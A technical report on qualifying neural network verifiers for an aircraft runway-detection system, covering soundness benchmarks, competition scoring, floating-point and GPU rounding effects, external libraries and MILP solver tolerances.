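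The most relevant results for the runway project come from the 16 networks with only convolutional, fully connected and ReLU layers. These networks have 137 of the planted counterexamples, and no verifier returned a false verdict on any of them.

### Bugs that hard problems miss

Zhou and colleagues also put deliberate bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to test whether SoundnessBench would detect them. One bug shrank the input region and the bounds on the neurons. Another made the search randomly discard some of the new cases at each step. On each of four small convolutional networks, they increased the size of the bug until the first false verdict appeared.

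The first false verdict appeared only when the bug shrank the bounds by 26–50%, or discarded 38–45% of the new cases. The team presents this as evidence that the benchmark works. It also means a verifier that discarded 30% of the new cases would have passed every test on those networks.

A likely explanation is that the verifier returns "verified" only when no cases are left. Each split replaces one case with two. If the verifier loses 30% of them, an average of 1.4 remain, so on a hard problem the number of open cases keeps growing until time runs out. The verifier then returns an inconclusive result, which doesn't reveal the bug.

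An easy problem would expose this bug much faster. One example is the earlier two-neuron network on [−1, 0.5], with the false claim that its output is at most 0.8 and the initial attack turned off. One split at 0 gives two cases, and the left one contains every counterexample. A verifier that loses 30% of its cases would return a false "verified" in about 30% of runs. Even if it lost only 1%, about 300 runs would have a 95% chance of exposing the bug. A good test set therefore needs both hard problems and small ones that the verifier can finish.

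### Shrinking a failing case

A false verdict on a network with thousands of neurons shows that the verifier has a bug, but not where the bug is. DelBugV, a tool that Elsaleh and Katz presented in 2023, uses *delta debugging* to reduce the network to a much smaller one that still triggers the bug. Delta debugging removes part of a failing input, runs the program again, and keeps the change only if the failure persists.

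A developer could isolate the average pooling bug by removing neurons and layers one at a time, checking after each removal that the smaller network still has a counterexample and that the verifier still returns "verified". If little more than a pooling layer remained, the developer would know which code to examine. An applicant reviewing the verifier's known problems could use the same result to conclude that the bug couldn't affect the runway network, which has no average pooling. The small network would also make a good permanent test, because a person could work out its answer by hand.

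DelBugV can't find new bugs, as Zhou and colleagues point out, because it needs a failing case to start from.

### The competition as a test

Eight teams entered VNN-COMP 2025, and one withdrew. The seven remaining tools competed on 16 regular benchmarks, and an extended track had nine more. The problems included collision avoidance, aircraft taxiing, malware detection and image recognition.

A correct verdict earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a timeout, crash or "unknown" scores nothing. One mistake therefore cancels 15 correct answers. The penalty is severe, but a tool that is right with probability *p* still gains from answering if

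10*p* − 150(1 − *p*) > 0,

which is true whenever *p* is above 93.75%. A certification authority would expect far more confidence than that.

A tool that wrongly reports "verified" is still penalized only if a competitor produces a working counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues say that future competitions may judge results directly against known answers, where they exist. In the longer term, they want to require proofs for "verified" verdicts.

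The table below gives the 2025 results under strict scoring and under tolerant scoring, which also accepted near misses of up to one millionth. The incorrect results include claimed violations without a counterexample.

| Tool | Strict score | Incorrect results | Tolerant score | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 0 | 1,600.0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 5 | 1,360.1 | 17 |
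| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 0 | 1,218.5 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 2 | 954.6 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 0 | 697.3 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 0 | 740.8 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 55 | 529.0 | 437 |

The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, so α,β-CROWN's 1,600 means it had the top score on all 16. Counting near misses as counterexamples made 19 of NNV's "verified" verdicts wrong. NNV lost 99 points as a result and fell from fifth place to sixth, behind nnenum.

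The scores are a poor guide to soundness. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, returned "verified" 1,122 times. The tolerant method reclassified 382 of those verdicts as wrong, but SobolBox's score fell by only 64 points.

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. According to Ladner and colleagues, a counterexample must now lie exactly within the input region. If the network's output for that counterexample falls short of violating the property by at most 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full points, but the organisers no longer use it to mark another tool's "verified" verdict as wrong. Under this rule, NNV would have kept its place in 2025.

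The α,β-CROWN team proposed the competition's version of SoundnessBench and added a second network to it in 2026. The 2025 description gave away the answers by stating that every problem had a counterexample. The new description states only that some problems do.

### What a qualification test has to add

These results can't replace the tests in a qualification package. DO-330 requires tests that trace to the tool's requirements, and SoundnessBench mainly tests one of the runway project's requirements, that the verifier returns "verified" only if the property holds. It doesn't test the others, such as rejecting unsupported layers.

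Detailed requirements might have exposed the average pooling bug earlier. If they had listed the permitted window widths and step sizes, a tester would probably have tried a case where the two differ. The runway project's requirements should similarly specify the sizes, steps and padding of its convolutional layers, not just that the verifier accepts such layers.

The applicant also has to test the exact version and settings that the project will use. Competition teams often submit special versions. The α,β-CROWN team, for example, asks people to use its competition version only to reproduce the results and its main version for everything else. Teams may also choose different settings for each benchmark, as NNV's developers do.

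Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report in *NNV3* that every change to NNV's code triggers tests of its main functions and of its results on established benchmarks. Developers' tests of this kind are good at detecting when a verdict changes. But if the old verdict was wrong from the start and nobody knows the right answer, the test may preserve the mistake.

A verifier's settings can change what its verdict means. In its probabilistic mode, NNV returned "UNSAT", the usual code for "verified", on three properties of an object detector. In this mode, the result means only that, with 99.9% confidence, at least 99.9% of inputs drawn from the sampling distribution give outputs within the computed set. The tool could therefore pass a test that only compares verdicts with expected answers, even though this mode isn't sound.

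Validation under ISO 26262 has a similar purpose. The project has to show that the tool meets the requirements for its intended use, analyse its possible malfunctions and how to detect them, and examine how it behaves in abnormal conditions. Running the project's tests on deliberately broken verifiers would show which malfunctions those tests can detect.

Neither standard requires the applicant to calculate the probability of a false verdict. An applicant can therefore meet the testing objectives for TQL-5 without showing that the program is sound. DO-333's soundness argument doesn't show this either, because it covers the method and not the code.

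### What zero errors would prove

Suppose a verifier returns a false "verified" on a fraction *p* of the problems that have a hidden counterexample. The rule for random inputs applies here too: if the verifier makes no errors on *n* independent, randomly chosen problems of this kind, we can say with 95% confidence that

*p* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

For SoundnessBench's 206 problems, the limit is 1.4%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 2,995 problems, and lowering it to one in a million would take about 3 million.

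The test problems aren't a random sample of the problems the runway project will face, so the 1.4% figure may not hold for the project. If it did, and 50 of the project's 1,000 regions contained counterexamples that the initial attack missed, the project could expect at most 0.7 false verdicts on average, which might be acceptable.

If SoundnessBench had not included average pooling, α,β-CROWN would have passed all 186 remaining tests, and the formula would have given an upper bound of 1.6% on its error rate. Yet on one of the average-pooling networks, it was wrong on all nine problems when it split on neurons.

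A software bug usually affects every problem with a certain feature, so tests that share a network are not independent. The limit depends heavily on what we count as one test:

| What counts as one test | Number | 95% upper limit if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|
| A planted counterexample | 206 | 1.4% |
| A network | 26 | 11% |
| A network design | 9 | 28% |

Even the 28% limit assumes that the nine designs are a random sample of those that projects use. Repeating the tests wouldn't help much. When Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with five random seeds, the bug appeared every time.

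SoundnessBench could also make a verifier look worse than it is, since its problems are harder than most in real work. But the tests with deliberately broken verifiers show that bugs can also go undetected on hard problems. Passing the same tests after a repair is weak evidence too, because the developers used those tests to find the bug. Service history is similarly limited as evidence if earlier projects used different networks.

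The runway project could get more relevant evidence by planting counterexamples in networks with the same layers and size as its own. In SoundnessBench, about eight planted counterexamples survived per network. At that rate, 2,995 problems would take roughly 380 networks. The problems still wouldn't be independent, and a verifier that timed out on most of them would pass even though the result wouldn't show that its proofs are right.

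## Rounding error and GPU nondeterminism

A verifier can pass every test with a known answer and still prove a property that the network on the aircraft lacks. Computers round their arithmetic, and they don't all round it in the same way. On a GPU, the rounding can even change from one run to the next. A certification project therefore has three separate questions to answer:

- Is the verifier's own arithmetic safe? Rounding may give it an upper limit that is slightly too low, and so a false "verified", even about the network in exact arithmetic.
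- Does a proof about the exact network hold for the network that flies, whose outputs contain rounding errors? The difference between these two networks is the *deployment gap*.
- If an assessor runs the verifier again, will the result be the same?

Resolving one question may leave the others open. For example, the exact proof checker written in Imandra resolves only the first. It confirms a theorem about a network that computes without rounding, but the network on the aircraft will round.

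### Why the order of a sum matters

A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100 million, the numbers that a computer can store in this format are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 rounds back to 100,000,000. The result of a sum then depends on the order of its terms:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1. Each neuron computes a weighted sum, often with hundreds of terms, so two computers that add the terms in different orders can produce slightly different scores from the same weights and image. ReLU adds no rounding error because it returns either its input or zero.

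Outward rounding, which PyRAT offers, doesn't fully solve this problem. If a verifier adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000, it bounds the first result between 100,000,000 and 100,000,008, and its final interval is [0, 8]. If it subtracts before adding 1, every step is exact, and the interval is [1, 1]. Both intervals contain the exact answer, 1. But if the verifier subtracts first and the aircraft's computer adds 1 first, the computer gets 0, which is outside the verifier's interval.

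### Five ways to run the same network

Jia and Rinard (2020) were the first to show systematically that rounding can defeat a verifier, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns each problem into one for the Gurobi solver. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on small photographs, each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They ran each network with five of the ways PyTorch can compute a convolution.

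For each network, they chose 32 images that MIPVerify had verified. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just verify it, then searched near the worst input in the region for one that the running network mislabelled. The table shows how often they found one.

| How PyTorch computed the convolutions | Digits (of 32) | Photographs (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
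| CPU, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, Nvidia's implicit matrix method | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Nvidia's Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

In total, the running network's output contradicted MIPVerify's result in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but less accurate than the others, accounted for 32 of them. About a quarter of the attempts succeeded on the CPU, the same share as on the GPU.

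Jia and Rinard also changed a single pixel by less than a millionth and found that the scores jumped irregularly. No ReLU had switched between active and inactive, so rounding alone caused the jumps. Two almost identical images can therefore get slightly different rounding errors, and one can search for the image whose error does the most harm.

The 82 failures don't give an error rate for ordinary work, because the dimmed images were chosen to be as close as possible to the point where the property fails. The experiment also doesn't separate the first two questions, because Gurobi's own errors and the network's 32-bit rounding could both contribute to a wrong claim.

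CROWN, an incomplete verifier, did better because its loose bounds acted as a safety margin. It verified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones. The margin did not protect against a network that Jia and Rinard designed themselves, for which CROWN's claim was false on all five implementations. They noted that a designer could also rescale the scores so that the tiny rounding errors looked like ordinary differences between classes.

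### Networks that change when deployed

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) study the deployment gap in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds hold for the exact network, and *practically sound* if they hold for every output the deployed network can produce. They prove that interval arithmetic with outward rounding is theoretically sound but not, in general, practically sound. If the computer may add the terms in any order, there is always a sum with a possible result outside the verifier's interval.

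To show that this matters in practice, they took a digit network with two convolutional layers and added a few neurons that compute a sum like the one with 100,000,000, whose value depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic. The network is 98.11% accurate under some conditions, but under others the added neurons make it output wrong labels and its accuracy falls to 0.11%.

The table gives the accuracy of one of these networks in eight environments. Flux is a machine learning library for the Julia language.

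| Images processed together | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

With PyTorch on a GPU, the network was almost perfect when it received images ten at a time and almost always wrong when it received the same images one at a time. Engineers often test in batches because it is faster, and this network would have passed a batched test on that GPU. A camera on an aircraft, however, delivers one image at a time.

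Szász and colleagues then gave the altered networks to verifiers in ten set-ups, with 100 images each. All ten set-ups caught the network in the table, because bounds computed in the usual order cover both of its behaviours. Six of the ten missed a second order-sensitive network, and Szász and colleagues attribute the other four results to luck. All ten missed a third, although none of the eight environments triggered its bad behaviour. All ten also missed a network that misbehaves when the precision differs from the verifier's.

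These networks were built to fail, so the results are little evidence of how often an honestly trained network behaves differently on the aircraft. A company that trains its own network has no reason to add such neurons, and a reviewer would treat large weights that cancel each other as a warning sign. The danger is greater for a company that buys a network from a supplier and relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept it.

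However, the same paper shows that bound propagation is practically sound if the deployed computer always adds in the same known order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules. An aircraft computer that runs one fixed program on one processor may meet these conditions, but a GPU server that handles varying batches probably doesn't.

If the order of addition is unknown, the verifier would have to cover the worst one. Szász and colleagues prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest terms first, don't always find the worst order, and they suspect that finding it in general is NP-hard.

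### Verifying the C code

Another way to close the deployment gap is to verify the deployed program rather than the ONNX file. A C program specifies the type of every number and how to compute the network's sums. *Software verifiers*, which prove properties of ordinary programs, can analyze 32-bit arithmetic directly.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a small example of an error that software-level verification can catch. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart just above 16 as just below it, so when the computer adds 1 to x, it rounds the denominator up by enough to outweigh the increase in the numerator.

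The researchers exhaustively tested 115 basic mathematical properties of this kind, on activation functions and functions from C's mathematical library, and found that 29 fail in 32-bit arithmetic. A proof about a network with smooth activation functions therefore can't assume the textbook behaviour of those functions. The runway network uses only ReLU, so it avoids this particular problem.

The full benchmark has 912 problems, and the property being checked holds in 450 of them and fails in 462. The problems range from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The team generated C code from the networks with converters intended for microcontrollers, and ran eight software verifiers with the settings their developers had chosen for a 2024 competition. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% of the problems, a wrong one on 3%, and no definite verdict on the rest, so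 about one in five of their definite verdicts was wrong.

C code doesn't remove every ambiguity either, because the language leaves the exact results of functions such as the exponential to each library. The team suspected this was limiting the tools and supplied explicit code for the functions, but the tools' results hardly improved.

The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, so the runway network, with up to 50,000 neurons, is far beyond what they can check. They improved after an earlier version of the benchmark appeared in 2023. For now, a project could use them on individual functions, and would need qualification evidence for them if it claimed credit for the results.

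### Why two GPU runs differ

A GPU divides a long sum among many threads, which each add up some of the terms. If the threads then add their results to a shared total as they finish, the order of addition depends on small differences in timing. The same program can therefore produce results that differ in their last digits on the same machine with the same input.

The choice of algorithm is another cause. Nvidia's library has several ways to compute a convolution, and PyTorch can be set to time them at the start and keep the fastest. If another job is using the GPU during the timing, PyTorch may choose a different algorithm, which can change the rounding. Jia and Rinard compared the first layer's outputs across their five implementations and found that each usually had its own pattern of errors.

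A new generation of hardware may split sums into parts differently or offer new number formats. Recent Nvidia GPUs, for instance, can round the inputs of 32-bit multiplications to about three significant digits to save time. Moving a verifier to a newer machine may therefore change its arithmetic even if its code stays the same.

PyTorch has a setting that makes it use a deterministic version of each operation, or stop with an error if it doesn't have one. The deterministic versions are often slower. The setting doesn't guarantee identical results on a different GPU model or with a different release of PyTorch, and it has no effect on programs outside PyTorch, such as Gurobi. It also doesn't make the results correct, because a deterministic sum can round in an unsafe direction every time.

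### What a last digit can change

Most last-digit differences inside a verifier have no visible effect, but branch and bound can magnify them when the verifier chooses which neuron to split next. For example, if the verifier splits the neuron with the highest score and the top two scores are 0.3170001 and 0.3170002, a rounding difference can reverse their order. The verifier then splits a different neuron and builds a different tree of cases.

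Both trees can lead to a correct proof, but one may be much larger. If the first has 9,000 cases and the second 14,000, a verifier that settles 100 cases a second takes 90 seconds in one run and 140 in the other. With a 100-second limit, the first run returns "verified" and the second times out.

A verifier with a time limit can return different verdicts on the same problem even if its arithmetic is perfectly repeatable, because the time a run takes depends on what else the computer is doing. A project that wants repeatable verdicts should limit the number of cases instead of the number of seconds.

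A verdict can also change when the computed lower bound on h(x) is very close to zero. One run may compute 0.00000003 and return "verified", while another computes −0.00000001 and keeps splitting the problem into subproblems. Neither run is wrong if the true minimum is slightly above zero, but the first verdict is false if the minimum is slightly below it.

| First run | Second run | What the engineers can conclude |
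|---|---|---|
| Verified | Verified | The verdict is repeatable, which doesn't show that it is right |
| Verified | Inconclusive | The runs don't contradict each other, but the final limits deserve a look |
| Inconclusive | Violated | The property fails if the counterexample is real |
| Verified | Violated | If the counterexample is real, the first verdict is false for the network that was run |

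Szász and colleagues ran the verifier β-CROWN in 64-bit arithmetic on both a CPU and a GPU, and it caught and missed the same altered networks on each. The test covered a handful of unusual networks and didn't measure how much the bounds or running times varied.

The runway project could measure the variation by running all 1,000 problems ten times on the machine it plans to use, and recording each verdict, the number of cases and the final lower limit on h(x). These runs would require only computing time. Problems whose verdict changes, or whose limit is within a millionth of zero, would need closer attention.

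### What the aviation rules mean by "deterministic"

DO-178B allowed only deterministic tools to be qualified, meaning tools that produce the same output from the same input data in the same environment. On a strict reading, a GPU verifier fails this test if a single digit in its log file changes between identical runs.

A research report for the FAA on software development tools, AR-06/36, describes the trouble this definition caused. Companies told the researchers that they didn't know how to show that a tool was deterministic. One difficulty was that tools call operating system routines, which the applicant can't fully inspect. The researchers concluded that the requirement appeared to be "not realistically testable".

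The FAA (2003) had already adopted a looser reading in Order 8110.49, which the research report quotes. Under this reading, a tool counts as deterministic for qualification if the applicant can show that every possible variation of its output is correct. The order's example is a drawing tool that stores its data in a sequence the user can't control. Tools that affect the final program on the aircraft must still meet the strict definition.

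This reading suits a neural network verifier well. If a property holds, "verified" and "unknown" are both acceptable answers, and if it fails, two runs may return different valid counterexamples. The applicant would have to show that the verifier never returns a false "verified", but not that its output, or even its verdict, is the same on every run. The applicant would therefore still have to answer the first question, whether the verifier's arithmetic is safe. The strict definition would probably apply to any of the verifier's limits that engineers copied into a monitor on the aircraft.

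The looser reading is now mainly useful as a precedent, because the FAA has replaced the order with 8110.49A, which drops chapters 5 to 16, including the chapter on tools. An applicant who wants to rely on the same reasoning should get the authority's agreement to it in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification.

DO-330 treats the machine as part of the tool's operational environment. Pothon explains that if only that environment changes, as when a company upgrades a workstation, an analysis of the change may be enough, and the user can do it without the developer. For a GPU verifier, the analysis should cover the GPU model and driver as well as the workstation, because either can change the order in which numbers are added.

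### What a project can do

The main remedies address different questions, so a project may need more than one.

| Remedy | Is the verifier's arithmetic safe? | Does the proof hold on the aircraft? | Is the run repeatable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward rounding | Yes | Only with the aircraft's order and precision | Not necessarily |
| Proven safety margin | Only if the margin also covers the verifier's errors | Yes, for the arithmetic that the margin assumes | No |
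| Running the verifier on one CPU thread | No | No | Usually, apart from timeouts |
| Certificate checked in exact arithmetic | Yes | No | The check is, even if the search isn't |
| Integer arithmetic in the network | Only if the verifier handles integers exactly | Yes, if the verifier models the same integer steps | No |

Running the verifier only on a CPU is the simplest change, but it does the least by itself. It helps mainly by allowing outward rounding, which PyRAT can't do on a GPU. CPUs are slower, so a verifier that needs a GPU to settle the runway problems in reasonable time would leave many more of them inconclusive. CPU runs with several threads can also add numbers in an order that varies between runs.

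A project can deal with the deployment gap by using a *safety margin*, which means proving slightly more than it needs. Suppose each class score on the aircraft's computer differs from the exact network's score by at most δ. The right class's lead over any other class can then shrink by at most 2δ, so a proof that h(x) > 2δ for the exact network guarantees the right label on the aircraft. If δ is 0.001, the verifier must prove that the right class always leads by more than 0.002.

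The hard part is finding δ. Running both versions of the network on many images gives only the largest difference that happened to occur. A project that wants a guarantee can use a standard result from numerical analysis. If a 32-bit computer adds up *n* products of weights wᵢ and inputs xᵢ, in any order, the error is at most about

*n* × 2⁻²⁴ × Σ|wᵢxᵢ|,

as long as no number becomes too large or too small for the format. Because this limit holds for every order, nobody has to find the worst one. For the sum of 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000, it allows an error of about 36, which easily covers the real error of 1.

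The limit is also very cautious. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1 and weights no larger than 0.1, it allows an error of 0.006. The real error is usually much smaller because some terms round up and others down, but a proof has to hold even when they don't cancel. Later layers carry these errors forward and add their own. In a deep network, the guaranteed δ could exceed the right class's lead in many regions, and the project would lose its proofs for those regions.

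Jia and Rinard warn against margins that engineers choose arbitrarily. A project might prove robustness for ε = 0.1 and claim it only for 0.09999, but nothing guarantees that the difference is large enough to cover rounding error. In one of their successful cases, the running network initially scored the right class 0.00032 above the others, so a margin of a millionth would have been far too small. A margin calculated from the weights avoids their objection that a designer can rescale the scores, because larger weights produce a larger margin. The margin still depends on how the aircraft computes its sums, and the formula above doesn't cover the Winograd method, which calculates different products, or formats with fewer digits.

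For this reason, Jia and Rinard recommend that a verifier's developers state which implementations its proofs apply to. The runway project's sample requirement on arithmetic refers to onnxruntime on the project's workstation. To support a claim about the aircraft, the requirement would have to refer to the aircraft's processor and software, or the project would need a separate argument that the workstation and aircraft implementations agree closely enough.

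Integer arithmetic avoids the problem because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, provided the total fits in the format. Jia and Rinard describe a related method for floating-point hardware. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. The 8-bit version of ACAS Xu that Airbus checked with PyRAT comes close to full integer arithmetic. Engineers have to choose integer arithmetic before training or convert the network afterwards, and conversion can reduce accuracy.

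Recording a certificate is the best way to handle nondeterminism in the search. The verifier can run on any GPU, and each run can split neurons in a different order and produce a different certificate. Once an exact checker has accepted one certificate, nobody needs to reproduce the run that created it.

A project can combine the certificate with a margin. The verifier would search for a proof that h(x) > 2δ, the checker would confirm the proof in exact arithmetic, and a separate calculation would show that δ covers every rounding error on the aircraft's computer. Somebody has to verify that calculation too, but it is a single pass through the network's layers, without search or splitting, so it is much easier to review than a verifier.

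## PyTorch, CUDA and commercial solvers inside the tool chain

Much of a verifier's arithmetic happens in software that its developers didn't write. α,β-CROWN's team wrote the search and the bounding library, but the calculations run in PyTorch and Nvidia's CUDA libraries, and on some problems the verdict comes from Gurobi. An applicant qualifying the verifier has to decide how much evidence to collect about these programs, some of which are closed source.

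### From the search code down to the GPU

When α,β-CROWN works on one runway image, its search code keeps a list of open cases and sends them in batches to the auto_LiRPA library, which breaks the bound calculations into matrix multiplications, convolutions and simpler operations. PyTorch carries these out with routines from Nvidia's libraries, which the driver runs on the GPU. The search code then closes every case whose lower bound on h(x) is above 0.

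Kaulen and colleagues report that, for smaller networks, the tool can also formulate the problem for a MILP solver, using bounds from auto_LiRPA. Gurobi then starts from bounds that the other layers computed, so errors in those layers can still affect the verdict.

| Layer | Error that could cause a false "verified" | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Search code | It loses a case that contains a counterexample | The team's tests, or a review of the public code |
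| auto_LiRPA | It uses a wrong formula for one type of layer | The same |
| PyTorch | An operation returns wrong values for arrays of a certain shape | The project's public code, tests and bug reports |
| CUDA libraries | A routine has a bug, or keeps fewer digits than expected | Nvidia's release notes, the applicant's own tests |
| Driver and GPU | A hardware fault changes a number | Error-correcting memory, a second run on another GPU |
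| Gurobi | It reports that no counterexample exists when one does | Gurobi's release notes, the applicant's own tests |

Many errors in these layers can't cause a false verdict. For example, auto_LiRPA can use any line αz with α between 0 and 1 as a lower bound for an undecided ReLU with input z. The tool searches for the best α by gradient ascent, and PyTorch calculates the gradients. A wrong gradient leads to a poor α and a loose but valid bound. But if a bug let α reach 1.2, the line would give 1.2 at z = 1, where the ReLU outputs 1, so it would no longer be a lower bound. Soundness depends on the step that keeps α in range and on the arithmetic that uses it, so a reviewer can spend less time on the optimiser and the rule for choosing which neuron to split.

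Features that remove cases deserve the most attention, because a mistake in one could discard a real counterexample. α,β-CROWN adds *cutting planes*, extra constraints meant to exclude only impossible combinations of values. In 2025 its team added Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of the region that it has shown to contain no counterexample.

α,β-CROWN's known false verdicts came from the average pooling bug in auto_LiRPA, not from the layers below it. PyTorch has far more users than any verifier, so somebody would probably notice a gross error in it quickly. But people who train networks rarely care about a small error in a sum, whereas a verifier can return a false proof because of one.

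### External components in DO-330

DO-330 uses the term *external components* for parts of a tool that its developer doesn't control, such as operating system routines or functions from a commercial or open-source library. PyTorch, the CUDA libraries and Gurobi all fit this description.

Pothon explains that the tool's design description must identify its external components and how the tool connects to them. At TQL-1 and TQL-2, somebody must also verify that this description is correct. Only TQL-1 requires tests that exercise the interface and functionality of every external function the tool uses. Engineers who copied the verifier's limits into a level A monitor would have to meet this requirement by testing each PyTorch operation used to compute those limits.

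At TQL-5 the applicant needs no design description, so the standard sets no separate objectives for external components. The applicant tests the installed tool against its operational requirements, and each test also exercises the external components the verifier uses. The car industry can take a similar approach. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) treats a formal verification tool as a black box under ISO 26262 and qualifies it by validating it on a set of tests. It also limits who may use the tool, to reduce the risk of misuse.

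Black-box tests cover a library only if they exercise the parts the project will use. Nvidia's libraries choose routines partly by the size of the arrays, so a two-neuron network may never run the routines that handle the runway network's 4,096 inputs. Similarly, a test doesn't check Gurobi if the verifier settles the problem without calling it. If the lower bound on h(x) is far above zero, a library could also return a noticeably wrong number without changing the verdict.

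The runway project could fill some of these gaps by comparing bounds as well as verdicts. α,β-CROWN runs on a CPU or a GPU, in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. Engineers could calculate the same bounds for the full-sized network on the GPU and on a CPU in 64-bit arithmetic, with the same values of α. A difference much too large to be rounding error would point to a fault in one of the libraries. This comparison wouldn't reveal an error in auto_LiRPA, because both calculations use its formulas.

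The applicant must also review known problems, and PyTorch's public tracker lists thousands of open issues. The applicant can first record which operations the verifier calls on the runway network, then review only the issues that concern them. If a PyTorch setting is faulty, the runway project could forbid it. A 2012 guide from Eclipse, an open-source platform for building software tools, describes a similar restriction for a compiler with a faulty optimisation, which users may run only at optimisation levels where the fault doesn't occur.

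The same guide proposes qualifying a tool piece by piece, with a qualification level, requirements and tests for each plug-in. It interprets DO-330 as requiring an unchanged commercial component to meet the same objectives as any other tool. The difference between this approach and Pothon's account of external components could be very expensive at TQL-4. If PyTorch is an external component, the applicant must identify it and describe its interface. If it counts as a commercial tool built into the verifier, the applicant may also need requirements and development records for it. An applicant should settle this with the authority before starting work, especially as each layer has its own releases. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a research verifier for ordinary software, warns that even one tool may need requalification whenever a release changes its capabilities.

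### How a MILP solver can hide a violation

To write a ReLU as linear constraints, a verifier adds a switch variable a that must be 0 or 1. For a neuron with input z between l < 0 and u > 0, and output r, the constraints are

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ ua, r ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the constraints force r to be 0, and if a = 1, they force r to equal z. The verifier adds the condition h(x) ≤ 0 and runs the solver to find a solution. An "infeasible" result means that no counterexample exists, so the verifier returns "verified".

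Solvers work in floating-point arithmetic and accept small constraint violations. By default, Gurobi treats a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by at most 10⁻⁶ (the *feasibility tolerance*), and an integer variable as whole if it lies within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number (the *integrality tolerance*). Users can reduce both tolerances to 10⁻⁹ but not to zero.

These tolerances often err on the safe side. Suppose u is 100,000 and the solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero. The constraint r ≤ ua then allows an inactive neuron to output 1. The solver may report a counterexample that the real network doesn't have, and running the network on that input exposes the error. The verifier must then return "unknown" or keep searching, because a failed counterexample doesn't show that the case is safe.

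A tolerance becomes dangerous when a program uses it to simplify the problem. MIPVerify, for example, tries to remove switch variables before the main search. According to Szász and colleagues, it first bounds each neuron with interval arithmetic, then tightens the bounds by solving linear problems. If a ReLU's input can never be positive, MIPVerify replaces its output with 0.

Suppose a neuron's input can reach 0.0000005 and the property depends on

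h = 0.3 − 1,000,000 × r.

The true minimum of h is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the property is false. If the solver or the verifier treats 0.0000005 as zero because it is below the feasibility tolerance, it removes the neuron. The tool then computes h as 0.3 everywhere and returns "verified". A single weight of a million would be unusual in a trained network, but three layers that each magnify a value a hundredfold have the same effect. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, the tool would find this violation but would miss one that depends on a still smaller value and a larger weight.

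The verifier can also misuse a correct result from the solver. Gurobi normally stops when its best solution is within 0.01% of the limit it has proved. Suppose it maximizes the two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1] to check that the output is at most 0.99995. It could stop with a solution of 0.99993 and a proved upper limit of 1. A verifier that compared the solution with 0.99995 would return "verified", although f(1) = 1. The verifier must use the proved limit instead. A qualification test in which the property's bound is just below the true maximum could expose this mistake.

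### Closed source and licences

Gurobi has been common in verifiers for years. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) lists it as the external solver for Marabou, ERAN, α,β-CROWN, Venus and Debona, while VeriNet used another commercial solver, Xpress. The competition report describes ERAN's floating-point arithmetic as sound, but careful rounding in ERAN's own code can't guarantee that Gurobi's answers are correct. Marabou ran Gurobi on some processors and its own search on others, so an applicant using this set-up would have to record which program produced each verdict.

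An assessor can't read Gurobi's code, and commercial software licences commonly forbid reverse engineering. Academic licences usually limit use to teaching and research, so a company can't assume that the free licence used for a published result covers certification work. Repeating a proof years later may also require a valid licence for the old version of the solver. None of this prevents qualification at TQL-5, which requires no developer data, but an applicant who needs a stricter level should negotiate access to evidence before buying the solver.

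The runway project may be able to avoid the problem by leaving Gurobi off the machine and accepting a few more inconclusive verdicts. α,β-CROWN's team uses the MILP formulation for smaller networks, and in 2023 it needed a Gurobi licence for only one benchmark.

### Marabou's vision transformers in 2023

A verifier that depends on a solver for a whole class of networks can return false verdicts, as Marabou did in the 2023 competition. It reported "verified" on all 200 problems in a benchmark of two small vision transformers, 100 for each network. α,β-CROWN's team later found these results unsound.

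Vision transformers use softmax, which turns scores into proportions, and bilinear operations, which multiply two computed values together. According to Wu and colleagues, Marabou can bound both and encode them for a MILP solver, but its own search doesn't support them. For this benchmark, Marabou computed bounds and then passed the problem to Gurobi. The benchmark's designers had removed the problems that simple bounds could settle, so most of the verdicts probably came from Gurobi.

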